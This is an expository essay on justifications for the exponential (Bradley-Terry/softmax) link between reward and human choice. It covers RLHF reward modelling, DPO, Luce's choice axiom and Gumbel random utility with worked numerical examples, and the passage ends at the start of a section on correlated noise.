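# Justifications for the exponential link between reward and human choice

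## The exponential link and what a justification has to show

The exponential link is an assumption about how people choose. It relates the probability that a person will pick an option to the option's reward, a number assigned by a model. Economists call this number utility. Many methods that train AI systems on human judgements rely on the link because they collect choices ("this answer is better than that one") but need numbers that a computer can maximise.

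Suppose that a person faces a choice set S, that is, the options on offer on one occasion. Under the exponential link the person picks option i with probability

P(i from S) = exp(βr_i) / Σ exp(βr_j),

where r_i is the reward of option i and the sum runs over every option j in S. The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how sharply choice follows reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the best option comes ever closer to certainty. The formula goes by many names. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list the Boltzmann distribution, the multinomial logit model and the Gibbs measure, and machine learning researchers also call it the softmax. When S holds only two options it reduces to

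P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_i − r_j))),

the logistic function of the difference in reward. This pairwise case is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians first used to rank competitors from the results of their matches.

Take three options with rewards 3, 2 and 1. The probabilities for two values of β are as follows.

| Option | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 2 |
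|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 20.09 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| B | 2 | 7.39 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| C | 1 | 2.72 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

If C disappears and β is 1, the person picks A over B with probability 0.731. The probabilities of picking A and of picking B are both higher than in the set of three, but the odds of A against B are still about 2.72 to 1.

### Three uses of the formula

Reward modelling is the practice of fitting a reward function, usually a neural network, to recorded human comparisons. Later work on language models often traces it to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The researchers showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. They assumed that the probability of preferring a clip depends exponentially on the reward summed over its length, and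 adjusted the network until the predicted probabilities matched the recorded answers as closely as possible. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the agent to collect as much of the learned reward as it could. The paper does not derive the exponential link, but relates it to the Bradley-Terry model, the Luce-Shepard choice rule from psychology, and the Elo ratings of chess players.

The authors also modified the formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, since raters make some errors however large the gap in reward. In the running example, this lowers the probability of choosing A over B from 0.731 to 0.708, and no gap can raise it above 0.95.

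The procedure is similar for language models. The trainers sample two answers to a prompt, and a labeller marks the better one. For each comparison, the reward model receives a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the labeller's choice. If the model scores the two answers one unit apart (at β = 1), the penalty is 0.31 when the labeller prefers the higher-scored answer and 1.31 when the labeller prefers the other. The trainers then optimise the language model for high reward while keeping it close to the reference policy, which is the model they started with.

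*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which fits the language model to the comparisons in one step, without a separate reward model. DPO still assumes the Bradley-Terry model of the labeller. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) includes a table of training methods in which two later methods replace that model, identity preference optimization with a squared margin and Kahneman-Tversky optimization with a model from prospect theory.

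The third use is older and starts from behaviour instead of stated comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, and economists do nearly the same thing in what they call dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the examples of an analyst who studies customers' coupon redemptions and an engineer who watches expert helicopter pilots. In this use, the options are actions, and the number in the exponent has to include what each action leads to later. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat, 2026) shows that the two disciplines arrive at the same softmax choice probabilities.

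### What choices cannot reveal

Adding 100 to every reward in the example makes the options worth 103, 102 and 101. This multiplies each exponential by exp(100β), which cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction, so the probabilities don't change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds the converse, that with β fixed, a constant shift is the only change to the numbers in the exponent that keeps the probabilities the same.

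For language models, preferences leave more than a single constant undetermined. Labellers normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that rewards which differ by a per-prompt constant give the same preferences. If an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 2, the scores therefore can't be used to compare them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single reward score is not a probability that the answer is correct, and that getting such a probability takes a further calibration step. Christiano and colleagues dealt with the undetermined constant by rescaling their learned rewards to a mean of zero.

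Choices alone also don't determine the scale of the rewards. Only the product βr enters the formula, so rewards of 3, 2 and 1 with β = 1 give the same choice probabilities as rewards of 30, 20 and 10 with β = 0.1. We therefore can't tell from the choices whether someone cares a great deal about the differences but chooses carelessly, or cares little but chooses carefully. Most researchers set β to 1, which puts rewards in units of log-odds, so a difference of one between any two options means odds of 2.72 to 1. Measuring β separately requires information from outside the choices. Kaufmann and colleagues describe work that estimated it from calibration questions whose true utilities the researchers already knew, and they note that such questions aren't available for most tasks.

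### Two claims in one formula

The exponential link runs together two claims that need separate support. According to the first, every option has some positive number v, its strength, and the person chooses each option in proportion to its share of the total strength on offer:

P(i from S) = v_i / Σ v_j.

The second claim is that strength is the exponential of reward, v_i = exp(βr_i).

The first claim does not imply the second. If strength equals reward, and A, B and C have rewards 3, 2 and 1, then their choice probabilities are 0.500, 0.333 and 0.167, and A beats B with probability 0.6. These probabilities are shares of positive strengths, but the link is linear, not exponential. This rule also fails the previous section's test, since adding 10 to every reward moves the probabilities closer to equality (0.361, 0.333 and 0.306). Under the exponential rule, only differences in reward matter.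 If strength is a continuous function of reward, and adding the same amount to every reward never changes the ratio of two strengths, then that function has to be an exponential. Most of the second claim's content therefore comes from this invariance, although it looks harmless, and an argument for the exponential has to explain why the chooser should respond to differences in reward and not, say, to ratios.

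The second claim is trivially true if r is defined as the logarithm of strength. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, write the probability of choosing an option as its share of utility and then define r as the logarithm of that utility. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, suppose that an annotator has an implicit probability distribution over outcomes and picks between two outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. They then prove that the best-fitting reward model has exp(r) proportional to that distribution, so here too r is a name for the logarithm of strength. Every positive number is the exponential of some number, so no experiment could refute the second claim in this form, and it adds nothing to the first claim about how the chooser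 behaves.

The claim becomes substantive once reward is used for something besides predicting choices, as it is in reinforcement learning. An agent that maximises expected reward is indifferent between B for certain (reward 2) and a coin toss between A and C (average reward 2). If it maximised expected strength instead, it would gamble, because the coin toss averages 11.4 against 7.39 for B. A person's choices among A, B and C as sure things are the same under both descriptions, so those choices cannot show whether the agent should average reward or strength. Sun and colleagues would reply that a reward model for language models need only put the responses in the right order, and that any increasing transformation of the true reward does so. That is correct when the task is to pick the top response from a list, but it does not extend to training that averages rewards over uncertain outcomes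 or weighs them against a penalty.

Justifying the exponential form leaves open what goes into the exponent. Christiano and colleagues use the sum of rewards over a clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) keeps the exponential form but replaces the sum with regret, which is roughly how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best available decisions.

### A rule for people and a rule for models

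The same mathematical expression turns up in preference training in a second place, where it has nothing to do with how people choose. The usual training objective is expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is a coefficient, here written λ, times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. As Rafailov and colleagues recall, the policy that maximises this objective gives answer y a probability proportional to

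π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ),

where π_ref(y) is the probability of y under the reference policy. This is a theorem about an optimisation problem. It holds whatever labellers are like, and it prescribes how a model should act, given that its designers have chosen that objective. The Bradley-Terry formula describes people and may simply be false of them.

The optimal policy's probabilities can also differ from the labeller's choice probabilities. If the reference policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and λ = 1, the optimal policy produces them with probabilities 0.343, 0.379 and 0.279. It produces B most often, although the labeller in the running example would pick A from the three about two times in three.

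DPO needs both formulas, which is perhaps why they are so often confused. Its derivation solves the policy formula for the reward, r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant, and substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry model, where the constant cancels. In the example, the logarithms are 1.23, 0.23 and −0.77, which are the original rewards, each lowered by 1.77. Solving the policy formula for the reward is exact, but that is no evidence that the Bradley-Terry model describes the labeller accurately.

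One can also deliberately define the reward as the log-probability of a generative model. Dumoulin and colleagues point out that fitting this reward to comparisons yields a model that reproduces the annotator's implicit distribution, with no separate optimisation step. This may serve people well if the randomness in the annotator's choices reflects a real spread of tastes, but if the randomness is error, the model learns to make errors at the same rate.

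### Four arguments, and what would make them independent

Researchers offer four main arguments for the exponential link. The first, Luce's choice axiom, assumes that the relative odds of two options do not change when other options are added or removed, and derives from this that each option has a strength. Dumoulin and colleagues build on the resulting choice rule as a reasonable hypothesis, but grant that the right model of annotators is "essentially an empirical question". The second argument uses random utility models, which assume that random noise is added to each option's value and the person chooses the option with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, this yields the formula. This is the standard argument in dynamic discrete choice, and Sun and colleagues use it to interpret disagreement among annotators. The third argument treats people as Boltzmann-rational,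 meaning that they aim for high reward but fall short because they lack effort or information. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon and colleagues, 2020) bases its general account of reward learning on this argument. The fourth introduces a yes-or-no variable for whether an action was optimal, assumes that the probability of "yes" rises exponentially with reward, and derives the formula by Bayesian inference. It comes from work on control as probabilistic inference. Rawat's other 2026 survey, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, presents a closely related argument in which the reference policy is a prior and the scaled reward is a log-likelihood.

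Surveys tend to list such reasons together. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, mention Luce's axiom, maximum entropy and a thermodynamic model of bounded rationality within a few lines, though they go on to criticise the formula. Kaufmann and colleagues give Luce's axiom and maximum entropy, along with the practical reason that the formula has a closed form with convenient gradients. Convenience is a good reason to use the formula, but it isn't evidence that the formula is true. The other reasons are derivations, and readers may well conclude from the number of them that the formula must be right. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on how the derivations are related.

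The premises would have to differ in substance, so that one could fail while another held. Different vocabulary does not guarantee this. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) observes that Gumbel noise in economics and maximum entropy in machine learning lead to the same choice rule. It also observes that maximum entropy can be stated in two equivalent ways, as choosing the least committal distribution that matches observed behaviour or as describing an agent with a bonus for randomness. Because these two statements are equivalent, they should count as one reason.

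The arguments would also have to reach the same conclusion. An argument supports only half the formula if it shows that the probability of choosing an option is its share of the total strength, but not how strength depends on reward. An argument about how a model should act doesn't support the formula as a description of how labellers choose.

Lastly, the same evidence must not be counted again for each argument. Suppose people in an experiment pick A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time, as the formula predicts for β = 1. All four arguments lead to those figures, so the result supports them equally. Separate evidence for each argument has to come from testing its premises: whether the odds of A against B stay the same when C is removed from the set, how the noise in people's valuations is distributed, and whether β rises when people have more time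 or more at stake. The optimality variable is harder to test this way because it is a modelling device that no one can observe.

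## Luce's choice axiom

R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, proposed the choice axiom in his book *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). According to the axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. If a diner orders soup twice as often as salad when those are the only starters, she should still order soup twice as often as salad after the restaurant adds a pie, however often she orders the pie. In symbols, for every choice set S that contains both i and j,

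P(i from S) / P(j from S) = P(i from {i, j}) / P(j from {i, j}).

Luce himself wrote the axiom as a choice in two stages. Let T be a smaller set inside S, with i in T. Then

P(i from S) = P(T from S) × P(i from T),

where P(T from S) is the probability that the choice from S falls somewhere in T. In the running example with β = 1, the choice from A, B and C falls on A or B with probability 0.910, and A beats B with probability 0.731. The product is 0.665, which is indeed the probability of picking A from all three.

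*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) proves that the two statements are equivalent. Dividing the two-stage equation for i by the same equation for j cancels P(T from S), so the odds of i against j are the same in S and T. Conversely, if the odds between the options in T are the same as in S, then P(i from S) divided by P(T from S) equals P(i from T).

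### From the axiom to strengths

Luce proved that the axiom holds exactly when every option has a strength v and the person picks each option with probability proportional to its strength. The theorem also requires positivity, meaning that each option in a pair has some chance of being chosen.

To prove the equivalence, suppose first that strengths exist. The probabilities of i and j in a set S have the same denominator, so their ratio is v_i/v_j whatever else S contains, and the axiom holds. Now suppose that the axiom holds, and let U be the full collection of options, assumed finite for simplicity. Define v_i as P(i from U), which is never zero because of positivity. In any smaller set S, the odds of i against j must be the same as in U, namely v_i/v_j. The probabilities in S are therefore proportional to the strengths, and since they add up to one, each option's probability is its strength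 divided by the total strength of the options in S.

The strengths are unique up to a common multiplier. If other numbers w gave the same probabilities, then w_i/w_j would equal v_i/v_j for every pair, so w_i/v_i would be the same for every option. In the example, the strengths from the proof are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and multiplying them by 30.19 gives the exponentials 20.09, 7.39 and 2.72. Multiplying every strength by the same number corresponds to adding a constant to every reward, and that constant cannot be determined from choices.

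The axiom is a strong assumption. Ten options form 1,013 choice sets of two or more. In principle, a person's choice probabilities in each set could be unrelated to those in the others, and describing them all would take 4,097 numbers. If the probabilities satisfy the axiom, nine numbers are enough.

### The product rule for pairs

When people only ever compare two options at a time, the axiom reduces to the product rule:

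odds(i over k) = odds(i over j) × odds(j over k).

Under Luce's choice axiom, the odds of choosing i over k equal the odds of i over j times the odds of j over k, because v_i/v_k = (v_i/v_j) × (v_j/v_k). Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, also gives this rule as a formula for the probability of choosing i over k in terms of the other two probabilities. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.667. The odds are 1.5 and 2, so the odds of A over C are 3, which is a probability of 0.75. The rule also excludes cycles, so if A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.6 each, C cannot beat A more than half the time.

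The product rule is also enough to guarantee that strengths can describe choices between pairs. If each option's strength is its odds against a fixed reference option, the rule makes the odds between any two options the ratio of their strengths. The Bradley-Terry model therefore needs only the product rule, which is weaker than the full axiom because it puts no condition on larger sets. Someone could obey the rule and pick A more often than B when only those two are offered, but pick B more often when C is also available. Comparisons of two answers at a time can't show whether labellers do this. In *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection of Menus*, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out that real datasets are typically missing some choice sets and some pairs, and they work out the conditions for Luce's rule in that general case.

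Fairly mild departures from the formula break the product rule. For example, Christiano and colleagues correct for raters who answer at random 10% of the time. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.708 each under this correction, the product rule requires A to beat C with probability 0.855, but the corrected model gives 0.843. The correction in effect mixes a chooser who follows the exponential link with one who tosses a coin, and the mixture violates the axiom even though each chooser satisfies it.

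The same thing can happen within one person over time. Perepelitsa (2019), in *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory*, studies a learner whose strengths depend on the outcomes of recent trials. On each trial the learner chooses in proportion to current strength, yet the long-run frequencies generally violate the axiom. They satisfy it only in the limit of a long memory, where the strengths stop fluctuating. So even if the axiom holds for each choice, it may fail in data pooled across people or occasions.

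### Luce's case for the axiom

The main rival when Luce wrote was the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's theory of 1927. Thurstone supposed that each option produces a fluctuating value in the mind and that the person picks whichever is larger at that moment. Yellott contrasts this imaginary process with Luce's axiom, which is an intuitively plausible constraint on choice probabilities that anyone can observe. Luce did not need to say what happens in the chooser's head or how any noise is distributed. An experimenter can check the axiom by counting choices, first with an option present and then with it absent. (The two theories make the same predictions if Thurstone's fluctuations are Gumbel noise.)

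In "The choice axiom after twenty years" (1977), Luce suggested that the axiom's greatest strength was perhaps as "a canon of probabilistic rationality", in a passage that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues quote. He regarded it as the natural probabilistic version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's principle applies to people who always make the same choice from the same set. If such a person picks A from a large set, she should also pick A from any subset that contains A.

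The formal connection between the two principles remained unclear until Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues dropped positivity, the requirement that every option have some chance of being chosen. They prove that a chooser satisfies the axiom exactly when the options she sometimes picks from a set are the best ones under some consistent ranking and she chooses among those in proportion to fixed strengths. For example, a labeller who never picks an answer with a factual error when a correct one is available, and who picks between two particular correct answers with odds of 2 to 1, can satisfy the axiom. But no finite rewards fit her choices under the exponential link, because it gives every answer some chance, however bad the answer is. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call positivity "unduly restrictive" because it may allow people to choose options that are plainly worse.

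Their theorem supports Luce's description of the axiom as a canon of rationality, but it doesn't show that people follow the axiom, and labellers may violate it. The axiom is also disputed as a standard of rationality, since adding a near-copy of one option should arguably take choices only from that option.

In *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*, Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen (2020) derive the axiom from an assumption about rankings rather than choices. They consider a person who ranks all the options, with some variation from one occasion to the next. They assume that the order of the lower-ranked options is independent of which options rank above them and in what order. With three options, for example, B is as likely to rank above C when A ranks first as it is in general. If the person then chooses the highest-ranked option from any set, her choices satisfy Luce's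 axiom. Researchers can observe the rankings only by asking for them.

### The missing premise

The proof of Luce's theorem involves neither reward nor an exponential. A chooser who follows the linear rule, with strength equal to reward, satisfies the axiom just as one who follows the exponential link does, since the odds of A against B are 1.5 with or without C. So does a chooser whose strengths are the squares of the rewards (probabilities 0.643, 0.286 and 0.071).

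Modern statements of the theorem can hide this because they often write the strength as e^v, where v is the logarithm of the strength. Writing it this way requires no assumption about how strength depends on reward. In *LESS is More*, which models human behaviour for robots, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) use Luce's axiom to make each option's probability its share of the total desirability, and then separately assume that desirability is the exponential of reward. Perepelitsa allows any positive, non-decreasing function of the learner's response, and later chooses the exponential because it is customary in models of learning.

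The premise that leads to the exponential is that choice between two options depends only on the difference between their rewards. I.e. there is a function g such that the odds of i over j are g(r_i − r_j). Consider three options whose rewards fall by s from the first to the second and by t from the second to the third. The product rule gives

g(s + t) = g(s) × g(t).

Since g(1) is positive, it equals e^β for some number β. Applying the equation repeatedly gives g(2) = e^(2β), g(3) = e^(3β) and so on. Two gaps of one half make a gap of one, so g(1/2)² = e^β and g(1/2) = e^(β/2). The same reasoning gives g(x) = e^(βx) for every fraction x. If a larger gap never lowers the odds, then for any other number x, g(x) lies between its values at nearby fractions, so it also equals e^(βx). The odds of i over j are therefore exp(β(r_i − r_j)), and the strength of an option is a constant times exp(βr).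 Luce's theorem extends the result from pairs to larger sets.

The derivation assumes that reward gaps of every size can occur. With just A, B and C, the premise requires only that the odds of choosing A over B equal the odds of choosing B over C, because both gaps are 1. The linear chooser violates even this requirement, since it chooses A over B with probability 0.6 and B over C with probability 0.667.

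Both premises are necessary. In the standard version of Thurstone's theory, with normally distributed noise, choice also depends only on differences, but the product rule fails. If A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.731 each, A beats C with probability 0.891 in this version and 0.881 under the exponential link. If we keep the axiom but assume that choice depends on the ratio of two positive rewards, the same functional equation applied to log reward gives strengths proportional to r^β, with the linear rule as the case β = 1. Aczél, Gilányi and colleagues characterise a version of Luce's model with exponents of this kind in *Consistent Aggregation of Simply Scalable Families of Choice Probabilities*.

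### When the difference premise has content

The difference premise holds by definition if reward is defined as the logarithm of strength, as it is for Sun and colleagues and for Dumoulin and colleagues. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) assumes a choice rule that satisfies Luce's axiom, explicitly defines utility as a constant times the logarithm of strength, and so obtains a softmax policy. He describes this step as practical, not normative, and adds that a clear normative justification for such policies "would be of great value".

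The premise becomes an empirical claim when researchers measure reward in some other way. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a person has a few seconds to choose among square codes, each made of 441 black or white cells, and receives one euro for every black cell in the chosen code. If reward is the payment in euros, the difference premise implies that she picks a code with 2 black cells over a code with 1 as reliably as she picks 202 over 201. That is hard to believe, because she can see the difference between one cell and two at a glance. The axiom might still hold for her choices, but strength would not be the exponential of the payment.

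Economists also measure utility through choices between lotteries. Under the standard axioms of expected utility, this method fixes utility up to a shift and a positive change of unit, so the zero point is arbitrary. This does not imply that choice probabilities must depend on utility differences. For example, if strength is u + c, where u is the measured utility, an analyst who moves the zero of u can change c to compensate and keep the predicted choices the same. Similarly, under the exponential link, the analyst has to change β whenever the unit changes.

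So the relation between lottery utility and choice probability requires its own assumption. *Axiomatization of Stochastic Models for Choice under Uncertainty* (Dagsvik, 2006) adds Luce's axiom to probabilistic versions of the expected utility axioms, and finds that different combinations of these axioms give different formulas for the choice probabilities.

### An axiomatic route to the exponential

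Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues do derive an exponential formula with empirical content, by comparing choices made under different deadlines. If t is the time available, the probability of choosing option i is proportional to

exp(u_i/λ(t) + α_i).

Here u_i is the option's value to the chooser, which stays the same at every deadline, and λ(t) is a noise level that falls as time increases. The number α_i is an initial bias towards the option, for instance from memory or earlier information. With no time to think, only the bias matters, and with unlimited time the person picks one of the best options. If the bias is the same for every option, the formula is the exponential link with β = 1/λ(t). The paper gives axioms on observable choice frequencies that hold exactly when the formula does, and shows how to recover its parameters from the data.

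At a single deadline the formula adds nothing to Luce's theorem, because any strengths fit it if we let α_i be their logarithms and make every u_i equal. It adds only the requirement that one set of values u work at every deadline. Suppose a person's strengths for A, B and C are r + c, where r is 3, 2 and 1 and c shrinks as she gets more time. She satisfies Luce's axiom at every deadline. With no time, c is so large that she picks evenly, so there is no bias. Without bias, the formula requires the log-odds of A over B to be the same multiple of the log-odds of B over C at every deadline. But the multiple is 0.71 at the deadline where c = 1 and her strengths are 4, 3 and 2, and 0.58 at a later one where c = 0 and they are 3, 2 and 1, so the formula does not describe her choices.

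Suppose instead that a person's strengths are r^(1/λ(t)), so that they are 3, 2 and 1 when λ(t) = 1, and 9, 4 and 1 when λ(t) falls to 0.5. The formula fits her perfectly, but u is the logarithm of r, not r itself. The deadline axioms can therefore establish that a single scale of value underlies a person's choices, and that the exponential is the right function of that scale. The scale is still derived from the choices, so researchers who measure reward in euros or through lotteries would need separate evidence before using that measure in place of u in the exponent.

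## Random utility with Gumbel noise

The second argument for the exponential link starts from a process that could produce the choice probabilities, the fluctuation of values in Thurstone's theory. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone (1927) inferred these fluctuations from the observation that a person who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions does not always prefer the same one.

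In a random utility model, each option i has a fixed reward r_i and a noise term X_i that changes from one choice to the next. The person picks the option with the largest total r_i + X_i. Suppose that on one occasion in the running example, the noise terms for A, B and C are −0.4, 1.1 and 0.3. The totals are 2.6, 3.1 and 1.3, so she picks B, even though A has the highest reward. How often this happens depends on the distribution of the noise.

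Thurstone used the normal distribution, but for a single observer he treated it as a definition. Nobody knew what a scale of perceived excellence might be physically, so he spaced the scale so that one observer's impressions of a sample form a normal distribution. Experiments could still count against this choice, because the same spacing must also make the impressions of neighbouring samples normal. He also suggested trying other distributions, such as triangular ones. The Gumbel distribution was not an obvious candidate in 1927 because, as Yellott notes, it only began to gain prominence in statistics a year later.

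### From waiting times to the exponential link

A standard Gumbel variable X falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). It has a mean of 0.577 and a standard deviation of 1.28, and large positive values are more common than equally large negative ones. The psychologists Holman and Marley showed that independent noise with this distribution gives exactly the exponential link. Yellott's version of their proof treats the choice as a race between the options.

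Let Y be the waiting time, in minutes, for an alarm that is equally likely to ring at any moment and rings once a minute on average. The probability of waiting longer than y minutes is e^(−y). The variable −log Y is at most x exactly when Y is at least e^(−x), which has probability exp(−e^(−x)). So −log Y is a standard Gumbel variable.

Now write each noise term as X_i = −log Y_i, with a separate and independent waiting time for each option, and let v_i = exp(r_i). Then

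r_i + X_i = log v_i − log Y_i = −log(Y_i/v_i).

The option with the largest total is therefore the one with the smallest Y_i/v_i. Dividing a waiting time by v_i is the same as making the alarm ring v_i times as often. The person in effect starts one alarm for each option, with alarm i ringing v_i times a minute on average, and picks the option whose alarm rings first.

Alarm i rings at time t with probability density v_i exp(−v_i t), and any other alarm j is still silent at that time with probability exp(−v_j t). Because the alarms are independent, these terms multiply, and integrating over t gives

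P(i from S) = ∫ v_i exp(−t Σ v_j) dt = v_i / Σ v_j,

where t runs from zero to infinity and the sum covers every option in S, including i. Since v_i = exp(r_i), this is the exponential link with β = 1. In the example the alarms ring 20.09, 7.39 and 2.72 times a minute, and A's alarm rings first with probability 0.665.

Multiplying every noise term by a scale s gives other values of β. The largest r_i + sX_i belongs to the same option as the largest r_i/s + X_i, so the choice probabilities are proportional to exp(r_i/s), and β = 1/s. The standard deviation of the noise is then 1.28/β. Choices cannot reveal this standard deviation by itself. *Generalized thurstone models for ranking* (Yellott, 1980) points out that choices identify at most the type of noise distribution, such as normal or Gumbel, and never its mean or variance.

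This derivation produces an exponential because the noise is added to the reward and has the same distribution whatever the reward is. Suppose instead that the person multiplies each reward by a random factor 1/Y_i. The option with the largest r_i/Y_i also has the largest log r_i + X_i, where X_i is Gumbel noise as before, so the choice probabilities are r_i/Σ r_j, the linear rule. Gumbel noise therefore makes each probability a share of total strength, and adding the noise to the reward makes strength the exponential of reward. The second assumption plays the same role as the difference premise in Luce's argument, and it is just as doubtful when researchers measure reward in euros or black cells.

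### Fluctuating impressions or unknown tastes

Daniel McFadden made the model standard in economics in the 1970s. Thurstone had treated the noise as a fluctuation inside the chooser, but McFadden assumed that people know what they want and used the noise to represent what the analyst cannot see about them. The formulas are the same either way, as McFadden (1976) explains in *Quantal Choice Analysis*. One person who draws new utilities before every choice produces the same probabilities as an experimenter who picks people with fixed utilities at random from a population and gives each a single choice. The second description appealed to economists because everyone in it is perfectly rational. According to de Palma and Kilani (2023), in *Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models*, mathematical psychologists often adopt the first description and econometricians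 favour the second.

Thurstone himself had extended his law from one observer to a group of judges, each of whom makes every comparison once. He granted that the normal distribution is a real assumption for a group, but thought it safe unless prejudices for or against particular features split the group.

Asking each labeller the same question twice distinguishes the two accounts. Suppose 731 of 1,000 labellers prefer answer A to answer B. If the labellers share the same rewards and their impressions fluctuate independently, each has a 0.731 chance of picking A every time, and 61% of them will give the same answer twice. If the disagreement comes entirely from fixed tastes, all of them will. With one answer per labeller, the data look the same in both cases, but the fitted rewards have different meanings. With fluctuating impressions, they describe what each labeller values once the fluctuations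 average out, whereas with fixed tastes they describe a population average that may not match any labeller's values.

Both kinds of variation are probably present. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020), which models people's choices between pairs of stimuli, uses a single Gumbel term for both noise in perception and thought and differences between participants. However, the sum of two independent Gumbel variables is not a Gumbel variable. Suppose each labeller's impressions fluctuate with standard Gumbel noise, and her own reward for each option differs from the population's by another independent draw from the same distribution. Over the whole group, A beats B with probability 0.661, B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability 0.794, whereas the product rule requires 0.792. Pooling people therefore breaks the product rule here too, though the gap is negligible for most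 purposes.

Fixed tastes are a bigger problem for the assumption that the noise terms are independent. In McFadden's example, people choose between a pony and a bicycle, and some prefer mechanical things to animals. That taste raises the value of every bicycle on offer, so the noise terms of two bicycles are positively correlated.

### What pairs and triples can show about the noise

The Holman-Marley proof shows that Gumbel noise is sufficient for the exponential link. Whether it is also necessary depends on which choices researchers observe. Yellott answered this question for models in which the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, and the difference X_j − X_i has a continuous, strictly increasing cumulative distribution.

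A choice between two options depends on the noise terms only through their difference, because a person chooses i over j when X_j − X_i is less than r_i − r_j. Adams and Messick proved in 1957 that choices between pairs satisfy the product rule for all rewards if and only if this difference has a logistic distribution. Gumbel noise has this property, and so does its mirror image, the distribution of −X, because changing the sign of both terms only swaps their roles in the difference. Yellott adapted an example by the statistician R. G. Laha to show that some other distributions also have logistic differences. He didn't expect anyone to base a theory of choice on Laha's example, whose formula fills at least a page.

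For options with rewards 3, 2 and 1, Gumbel noise and its mirror image give the same choice probabilities in every pair, but different probabilities when all three options are available.

| Choice | Gumbel noise | Mirror-image Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| B over C | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| A over C | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| A from all three | 0.665 | 0.702 |
| B from all three | 0.245 | 0.245 |
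| C from all three | 0.090 | 0.053 |

With mirror-image noise, the odds of A against B are 2.72 in the pair and 2.87 in the set of three, which violates Luce's axiom. Yellott proved that, among the models he considered, choices from pairs and triples satisfy the axiom for all rewards if and only if the noise is Gumbel, up to a shift and a change of scale. McFadden also states that Gumbel noise is necessary and sufficient for Luce's formula, although he calls the distribution "Weibull", which is now the name of a different distribution.

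Yellott's proof uses the characteristic function c(t) of the noise, the average of e^(itX) over the noise term X. For each t, c(t) is a complex number with a size and a phase, and the whole function determines the noise distribution. Choices between pairs determine at most the distribution of the difference between two noise terms. The characteristic function of that difference is c(t)c(−t), the square of the size of c(t), so choices between pairs don't determine the phase. Choices from three options determine the joint distribution of two differences, whose characteristic function, c(s)c(t)c(−s−t), also depends on the phase.

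Suppose that another distribution, with characteristic function g, gives the same products (after a change of unit if necessary). The ratio h(t) = g(t)/c(t) then satisfies

h(s) × h(t) = h(s + t),

which is the equation that produced the exponential from Luce's axiom and the difference premise. In this setting, its only solutions have the form h(t) = e^(ibt), which means that the second distribution is the first one shifted by b. The argument divides by c(t), so c(t) must never be zero, and for Gumbel noise it never is.

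In 1977 Yellott conjectured that the result held much more widely, so that experiments with three options could always tell noise distributions of different types apart. The next year he refuted his own conjecture. Yellott (1978), in *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models*, presents two distributions with densities

sinc²(x)(1 + cos 10πx) and sinc²(x)(1 + sin 10πx),

where sinc(x) is sin(πx)/(πx). The first is symmetric and the second is not, yet they give identical choice probabilities for every pair and every triple. Their characteristic functions are zero except on three short intervals, which leaves room to change the phase without changing any of the products. The theorem about Gumbel noise survives, because it covers any rival distribution, including one whose characteristic function has zeros.

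Pairwise comparisons therefore can't distinguish Gumbel noise from its mirror image, and the difference doesn't matter for predicting choices between pairs. It matters if a developer uses the fitted rewards to predict which of several answers a person would pick. If the developer assumes Gumbel noise but the noise actually follows the mirror image, the prediction for A in the example is almost four percentage points too low.

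### When the noise terms are not independent

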